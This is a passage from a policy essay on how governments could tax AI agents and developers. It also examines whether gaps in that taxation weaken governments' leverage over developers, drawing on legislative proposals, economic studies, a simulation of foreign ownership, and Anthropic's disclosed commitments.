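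Company R could also avoid a token tax by setting up a subsidiary in a country without one, having the subsidiary buy access to the model, and using that access from Country R. To prevent this, the law would have to tax AI where a business uses it and make the business report the tax itself, much as VAT's reverse charge does.

Bundling is a simpler way to reduce the tax. If the developer includes storage, training and support in its contract with Company R and attributes only 4 million of the 12 million to the model, the 5% tax falls from 600,000 to 200,000. Inspectors could compare the 4 million with the developer's public prices, as they can for fees within a group. Bundling wouldn't reduce a fixed charge per token, because the number of tokens doesn't depend on how the contract divides the price.

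Company R's service is also a bundle. Its customers buy finished accounts, and their invoices need not show how many tokens were used to produce them.

### Should governments tax a business input?

Economists usually prefer to tax what people consume, not what businesses use to produce it. In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings Institution article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would accept a token tax on consumers' use of chatbots but not on the use of AI in manufacturing or research. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the article.

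One problem is that the tax builds up in prices, because a business customer can deduct the VAT on its bookkeeping but gets no credit for a token tax included in Company R's price. The tax also favours companies that build their own models, since a rival of Company R that did so would pay no outside developer. Casar's bill counts some transactions between related companies to limit this advantage.

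A tax on inputs can also make production more expensive than it needs to be. Suppose an agent can do a job for 98 and a clerk for 100. A 5% tax on the agent raises its cost to 102.9, so the firm hires the clerk, although the agent is cheaper before tax.

Supporters of AI taxes would reply that existing taxes already favor the agent over the clerk. If 30 of the clerk's 100 goes to the government in income and payroll taxes, the firm saves 2 by choosing the agent and the government loses 30, unless the clerk finds another job. A tax on AI would reduce this bias, although a 5% rate recovers only 4.9 of the 30.

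The amounts of revenue at stake are large. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that taxes on labour provide about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue. The Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that the head of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies AI's economic effects, described a model at the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026. In the model, AI displaces about 30% of workers in OECD countries over ten years, and government revenue falls by 3–4%, or by about 8% if profits also move abroad.

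In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel are less worried about American revenue. They cite a study in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, lowering projected debt 30 years from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. The reduction is largest when income shifts from workers to owners of capital.

These forecasts differ partly because they cover different countries. Many of the largest AI developers are American, so the United States can tax at least some of the profits that replace wages. A country that imports AI may lose tax on wages without gaining much tax on profits. This applies to Country R, because the 12 million that might have paid its clerks goes to Country D. The argument based on lost labour taxes is probably strongest for such countries.

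Even then, a tax on AI may be the wrong remedy. Gordon and Patel point out that such a tax cannot both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money. They would instead tax income from capital more effectively. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, also consider AI-specific taxes ill-suited and say that people ultimately bear the burden. They would tax rents, the profits beyond those needed to make an investment worthwhile.

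This is good advice for Country D, where the developer earns its profit. Country M can't follow it as easily, because it has no right to tax the profits of the developer or Company R. A market country's realistic alternative to a token tax is usually VAT.

A separate reason to tax AI is its external costs, which fall on people outside the transaction. Faivre and Cen's clearest example is electricity. A utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on electricity encourages the centres to use less, and a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to make their demand more predictable.

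Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with steel is less persuasive here, because taxing a business input can improve efficiency if its price leaves out harm to others. But the tax has to match the harm, and a token tax would charge the same whether a model ran on spare power at night or overloaded the grid. Faivre and Cen add that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. Country M has no data centres in this case, so it cannot use the electricity argument to justify taxing Company R.

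The dispute about inputs extends to existing tax breaks. Ramzanali counts state sales tax exemptions among the ways the tax code helps fund the AI boom. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that generally available exemptions for business inputs make the tax system more neutral. Both can be right, because an exemption is neutral if every business gets it but favours data centres if only they do.

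### Laws, bills and papers

Few of these taxes exist outside proposals, and most of the activity is American:

| Tax | Status |
|---|---|
| Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity | State lawmakers have approved it |
| US fee of 15% on certain AI chip sales to China | The government was charging it in November 2025, technically as an export control |
| One cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres | House bill |
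| Casar's tax on tokens or AI revenue | House bill, sent to two committees |
| Bernie Sanders's one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to give Americans shares in them | Senate bill |
| Ron Wyden's tax on data centres' gross receipts | Draft from Senate committee staff |
| Steyer's charge per unit of data | Campaign proposal |
| Irwin's token tax | Research paper |

Faivre and Cen describe Virginia's tax as apparently the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government found no formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress, but by mid-August members had introduced the three bills in the table.

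None of the three has become law. A tax may still pass Congress more easily than other rules for AI, because the Senate can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

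## Judging whether the gaps weaken governments' leverage over AI developers

Besides collecting money from an AI developer, a government may want it to test a model before release, report accidents or withdraw a dangerous product. Leverage is the ability to change a company's conduct by imposing a burden on it or withholding something it needs. A country that collects 36 million a year from a developer has leverage only if the developer would behave differently to avoid paying.

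Most of the gaps in taxing AI agents concern companies that use models, such as Company R, rather than the companies that develop them. When Country M fails to tax Company R's profit, the developer in Country D still receives its 12 million, so any effect on governments' leverage over the developer is indirect.

Tax can affect governments' leverage over AI developers in four ways. It funds regulators and the rest of the state, gives officials information about a business, and gives the government a charge it can threaten to impose. It can also make a government depend on a few large taxpayers, who then have leverage over it.

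### What tax gives each kind of country

In Company R's case, Country D is the developer's home, Country S hosts the servers, and Country M is a market with neither.

| | Developer's home (D) | Host of data centres (S) | Market with neither (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Tax on wages, and on profit once there is any | Tax on electricity, property and a routine profit | VAT, and sometimes a DST |
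| Information | The developer's accounts, records and staff | Electricity use, and who rents capacity | Local sales |
| Threat of a charge | Strong, unless the company can move | Strong until the chips need replacing | Weak for a small country acting alone |
| Dependence on a few taxpayers | Potentially high | High only if the country is small | Low |

The home country usually gets the most tax revenue. Saadoun cites an analysis of six large American technology companies. They earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024, but only 30% of the taxes they reported went to foreign governments.

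But regulating AI costs little compared with running a country. A regulator with 100 specialists who each cost 200,000 a year needs 20 million, which Country M could raise from the VAT on ten companies like Company R. The gaps therefore shouldn't stop most governments from paying for supervision. A larger danger is that AI reduces revenue from the wage taxes that fund other public spending. A government in financial trouble may accept poor terms from any company that offers to invest.

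Tax records cover sales, costs and suppliers, but not whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Secrecy laws also usually restrict what a tax authority may pass to other regulators, and under the OECD's model treaty, Country M can normally use information from Country R only for tax. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's contracts and costs comes from the prospectus that American securities law required the company to publish before it could sell shares.

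A government can use a tax as a threat only if the amount owed depends on the developer's conduct. Under a flat 3% tax on revenue, a developer owes the same whether or not it tests its models. In a longer Brookings paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxation as a way to raise revenue and deliberately leave aside its use to influence developers' conduct.

Suppose Country M charged 3% of local sales to developers that passed an independent safety test and 6% to the rest. The invented developer, with €1.2 billion of sales there, would owe an extra €36 million a year if it failed. To avoid that, it would pay €10 million for the test, but it would not delay a model for six months if the delay cost it €500 million worldwide. If twenty countries of the same size charged the same rates, the extra tax would be €720 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

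### What Anthropic's commitments give host countries

Data centres look like a better source of leverage because they can't be moved once built. Political scientists have long described an "obsolescing bargain" in mining, in which a company can demand good terms before it digs, but the host government can demand more once the mine exists.

Anthropic's plans suggest how large such investments could become. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported future spending commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic expects to incur about half of that, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030.

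These are promises to pay for computing capacity in buildings that Anthropic does not own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the arrangement, based on an earlier version of the filing. Even under Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for dedicated data centres, partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. It also buys capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

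A host government can therefore tax or regulate the owner of the site, but it can put pressure on Anthropic only through a contract. If the owner can pass on a new tax, Anthropic pays more; otherwise the owner bears the cost and Anthropic has no reason to change anything. Anthropic has also built software that distributes its work among different chips and cloud providers. Forlini describes this as a way to depend less on any one supplier, and it probably makes Anthropic less dependent on any one host country too.

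Leaving quickly would still be expensive, because short-term capacity costs Anthropic significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Some agreements may also require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to conditions or termination rights, so about three-quarters looks firm.

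The host's advantage also fades faster than it would with a mine. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* puts the useful life of the most advanced AI chips at two to three years, compared with 15 to 30 years for the building around them. Suppose a centre in Country S contains chips worth 7 billion in a building worth 3 billion. The operator will accept a new tax of 100 million a year, because moving would waste much of what it has spent. But when the chips need replacing, it can spend the next 7 billion elsewhere. Country S has to win the investment again every few years, which limits what it can demand of the operator.

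The commitments may give more leverage to market countries. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so its sales must keep growing to cover these bills and its other costs. A developer with fixed bills of this size can't easily give up a large group of customers.

### A simulation of foreign ownership

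Market countries could lose leverage gradually if the owners of AI bought up the rest of the economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, by Leonard Wossnig of University College London, examines which taxes would prevent this.

The computer model represents a country's 2,000 households, business sector and government, along with the rest of the world. Every payment is somebody else's receipt, so money can't appear or vanish. Over 600 periods, robots take over most routine work and AI takes over nearly all office work.

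A foreign company owns the AI and charges local businesses a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in the office-work sector, or about 13% of national output. Businesses deduct the fee, so corporate tax doesn't cover it. The foreign owner uses the money to buy shares in local businesses and earns further income from them.

Wossnig compares three taxes and one policy on where the servers are:

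| Policy | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the fee | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the fee, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 40% |
| 80% of the AI servers abroad, no tax | 0 | 69% |

The robot tax has little effect because robots in the economic model earn only an ordinary return. Moving the servers has no effect in the long run because the lasting profit comes from the AI model, not the machines. The withholding tax reduces foreign ownership most because it takes money directly from the fee and gives it to residents.

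Neither of the two effective taxes is available in this form today. A 30% withholding tax is well above what treaties usually allow. The levy is charged on the value AI adds plus the licence fee, so its 10% rate isn't comparable with the 3% that a typical digital services tax charges on gross revenue.

### What the 70% depends on

The foreign owner's share of the capital, roughly 70%, depends mainly on what the owner can do with its money. The basic version has no trade in goods, so the owner can only buy local assets. When Wossnig lets it spend the whole fee on the country's goods instead, its share falls to zero. The country is still worse off, because less money goes into investment and output falls to about 70% of its level in the basic version. The real share is somewhere between 0% and 70%, and Wossnig treats an even split between goods and shares as a reasonable middle case.

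In the main version, foreign ownership persists because the licence fee pays for new purchases in every period, so the fee also has to last. In a simpler version without the fee, foreigners start with 60% of the capital and drop below 5% by about period 170, even with no special tax, because local savers and the government buy them out.

Wossnig assumes the size of the fee rather than estimating it from data. The ranking of the taxes stays the same when the fee ranges from 10% to 40% of the value of office work. If AI owners gain more power to raise prices, the foreign share reaches 82%. If competition from free models eliminates the fee, the foreign share and the tax revenue both fall towards zero. Most developers are still trying to make a lasting profit, so the fee is a prediction about a mature market.

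One experiment in Wossnig's model comes close to measuring the effect of a tax gap. It lets the owner record part of its fee in a low-tax country, as a corporate group can do by changing its internal prices. With all the taxes in place, the modelled country's revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%. In this model, poor rules for assigning profit to countries do more harm than locating servers abroad.

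The results are useful for ranking taxes, but they can't show that a government would lose leverage, because the model doesn't include lobbying, threats to leave or retaliation. A company that owned much of Country M's economy would have influence there, but it would also have shops, factories and bank accounts that Country M could tax or seize, which a developer selling from abroad doesn't have.

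### When a state lives on AI taxes

Closing every gap could create a different problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their governments as AI takes over their economic roles. As Irwin and colleagues summarise the argument, governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and support. If AI provided most economic growth, governments would need less of both.

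In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare such governments to oil states. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools and hospitals, because it gains when people are educated and healthy, while a government funded by oil doesn't depend on productive citizens for revenue. They suggest watching where public revenue comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

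This argument is about the taxes governments collect as well as those they miss. Suppose Country D collects 10 billion a year, 2 billion of it from one developer. If its safety regulator halted the developer's main product for six months, the treasury could lose 1 billion, a tenth of its annual tax revenue. Country M, which collects almost nothing from the developer, has no such reason to hesitate. *When Capital Buys Intelligence*, a response to Drago and Laine, makes the similar point that governments might cater to AI companies so that the companies stay profitable and keep paying tax.

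Irwin and colleagues use the danger to argue for a token tax, and want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. INET Oxford's summary of Irwin's later project likewise presents token taxes as a way to prevent an extreme concentration of power. But a token tax would also make the state depend on AI companies. Acting early might help citizens secure a share of the money while they still have influence, but it wouldn't remove that dependence.

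Experience with oil supports a weaker version of the argument. Irwin and colleagues include Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Drago and Laine cite research by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that treats Oman as a success. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. By 2010, about 9 in every 1,000 children died young in Oman, compared with 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared revolt.

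Norway avoided the curse in another way, by being a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine quote a passage that likewise exempts countries that built strong states before the money arrived. This is encouraging for today's democracies, although they doubt that many are as well run as Norway. They also expect AI to weaken the threat of revolt, because governments could use it to watch and control people.

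Paying tax may also not be why governments listen to people. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but politicians court them because they vote. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the people with the most political influence are already likely to pay less than their fair share. That weakens the link between paying tax and having a voice, but the article reaches a bleaker conclusion than Drago and Laine do, arguing that it is delusional to hope democratic institutions will restrain AI companies.

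The fiscal argument is most convincing for a small country with one dominant developer and weak elections. Ireland, a healthy democracy, showed a milder form of the same interest in protecting companies that provide tax revenue when it opposed the EU's digital levy. A country can reduce its dependence by saving AI revenue in a fund and spending only part of the return, as Norway does with oil money. The fund should probably avoid buying large stakes in the developers, because the government would then lose money whenever it regulated them.

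### Market access, chips, licences and lawsuits

A government can put pressure on a developer without using tax, most obviously by closing its market to the developer. The invented developer earns €240 million of profit on its sales in Country M and would lose at least that much if Country M banned it. A 3% DST would cost it at most €36 million.

Such a threat can work even for a medium-sized market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check. These changes were easy to make, though. A developer might give up 4% of its sales rather than redesign its main model. The threat also becomes less believable as local businesses rely more on the service, because a ban would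 hurt them as well.

Controls on advanced chips are more powerful, since a developer can't train a leading model without computing power. But only the few countries that design or make the chips or chipmaking machines can use such controls. They are no help to Country M, and they are better at slowing a foreign rival than at making it run a particular safety test. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models despite American controls. Wossnig reports that by early 2026 their open-weight models led the download charts.

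Selling exceptions can also weaken a control. When the United States charged its 15% fee on some chip sales to China, it gained a financial interest in allowing them.

A licence can be much more precise than a tax. A government can require a specific test and refuse permission until the developer passes it, whereas a taxed developer can pay and carry on. The government needs experts who can judge the test and a law that allows it to refuse permission. In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote rule would make that law harder to pass than a tax.

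Lawsuits make a developer pay according to the harm it causes, and a government doesn't have to predict that harm. Compensation can also be easier to collect across borders than tax. Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States have traditionally refused to enforce foreign tax debts, but they often enforce foreign judgments that award compensation. A victim in Country M might therefore collect money in Country D that Country M's tax authority couldn't.

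Liability depends on finding someone to sue, so it has some of the same tracing problems as tax. If an unidentified agent defrauds a shop, the shop needs to know who ran the agent and which model it used. Records that connect agents to their owners would help the shop's lawyer as much as they would help a tax inspector.

Courts in a developer's home jurisdiction can restrict its work as well as award money. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that nonprofits in California were asking a court to bar five groups of developers from developing or deploying more capable systems. If the nonprofits won, the order would affect developers far more than any tax now under discussion, but the case has only begun.

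The home government can also stop buying from a developer. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that American officials labelled Anthropic a risk to the national supply chain and that the Pentagon ended contracts with it. Anthropic challenged these actions in court. It also raised $65 billion from investors and kept growing quickly, so it still had access to money and customers despite its own government's hostility.

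For the developer's home country, these tools generally give more leverage than tax because they can stop a product rather than just make it more expensive. A country that hosts data centres can refuse permits or power. A market country's best tool is control over access to its customers, particularly if it acts with other countries. Tax is still useful in all three kinds of country because it pays for the people who write the licence conditions and run the tests.

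### Retaliation or poor tracing?

Market countries don't struggle to find the companies that owe digital taxes, so poor tracing is not what limits them. Britain collects its DST from a small number of well-known groups, and American pressure made Canada withdraw its tax. A large developer's sales in Country M are much easier to find than those of a thousand small agents, because the developer has published prices, known customers and often public accounts.

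American retaliation can cost far more than a DST raises. Suppose the invented developer is American, Country M collects €36 million in DST from it, and the United States responds with a 10% tariff on €2 billion of Country M's exports. The tariff would come to €200 million a year. American buyers would bear some of it, but if the exporters absorbed only a fifth, they would lose €40 million, more than the DST raised.

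Wossnig does not model retaliation but discusses the choice it creates. A country that imports AI can tax the fee and risk retaliation, support competing open-weight models and give up the revenue, or do neither and accept more foreign ownership. Wossnig argues that taxing the fee becomes more worthwhile as automation proceeds, because more money is at stake. That is plausible, but a larger AI industry would also give the United States more reason to defend it.

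Even if the US government had no objection, tax treaties would stop Country M from taxing the developer's profit. The evidence Hebous and colleagues found on digital services taxes is also consistent with local users bearing the tax, and a tax borne by Country M's own businesses puts little pressure on the developer. Saadoun attributes the modest results of countries that act alone to weak enforcement, and adds that they risk retaliation.

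Tracing is often the main obstacle to taxing small sellers and agents with hidden owners, and better payment records would bring in money from them. Treaties and trade threats matter much more for the few companies that develop the leading models. Perfect records of Company R's sales would help Country M collect its 2 million of VAT, but they would barely affect Country M's power over the developer.

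Governments that regulate instead of taxing still risk retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital regulations. VAT is less likely to provoke retaliation because local sellers charge it too, which makes it hard to call discriminatory. For the same reason, it puts no special pressure on AI developers.

Countries could resist better together, since tariffs on dozens of partners would raise prices for many more American buyers. Saadoun reports that African governments have proposed that the UN tax convention let countries tax companies where payments and market engagement take place. The proposal would apply much more widely than the OECD's Amount A, which would cover fewer than 100 groups and less than 2% of global profits, according to an IMF estimate cited by Hebous and colleagues.

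### The taxes that developers propose

Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested higher taxes on their own industry. Saadoun describes these proposals as part of the companies' case for widespread adoption of AI. Anthropic's chief executive suggested a tax of about 3% on model revenue, which is specific enough to test against the company's accounts.

At that rate, Anthropic would have owed about $510 million on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. If it had absorbed the whole amount, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to nearly $1.1 billion. But Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so ordinary competition cost it more than the tax would have. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A 3% tax would be a real expense, but too small to make such a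 company give up a model it wanted to release.

Developers have reasons to support a modest tax. It could pay for help for people who lose their jobs, and so reduce opposition to AI. It would also apply to their competitors, and they could pass some of it on to customers. They may also prefer a predictable bill to a licence that a regulator could refuse. If the developer's home country collects the tax, customers in Country M may pay part of it while Country M gets none of the revenue.

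However, self-interest doesn't fully explain the 3% proposal. A developer whose main business is selling access to its models would pay more, relative to its size, than a conglomerate that uses AI mainly inside other products. The tax could also push customers towards open-weight models that they run themselves. Casar's bill includes a 3% tax on AI revenue, and whether developers lobby for or against it would be better evidence of what they want than a proposal that commits them to nothing.
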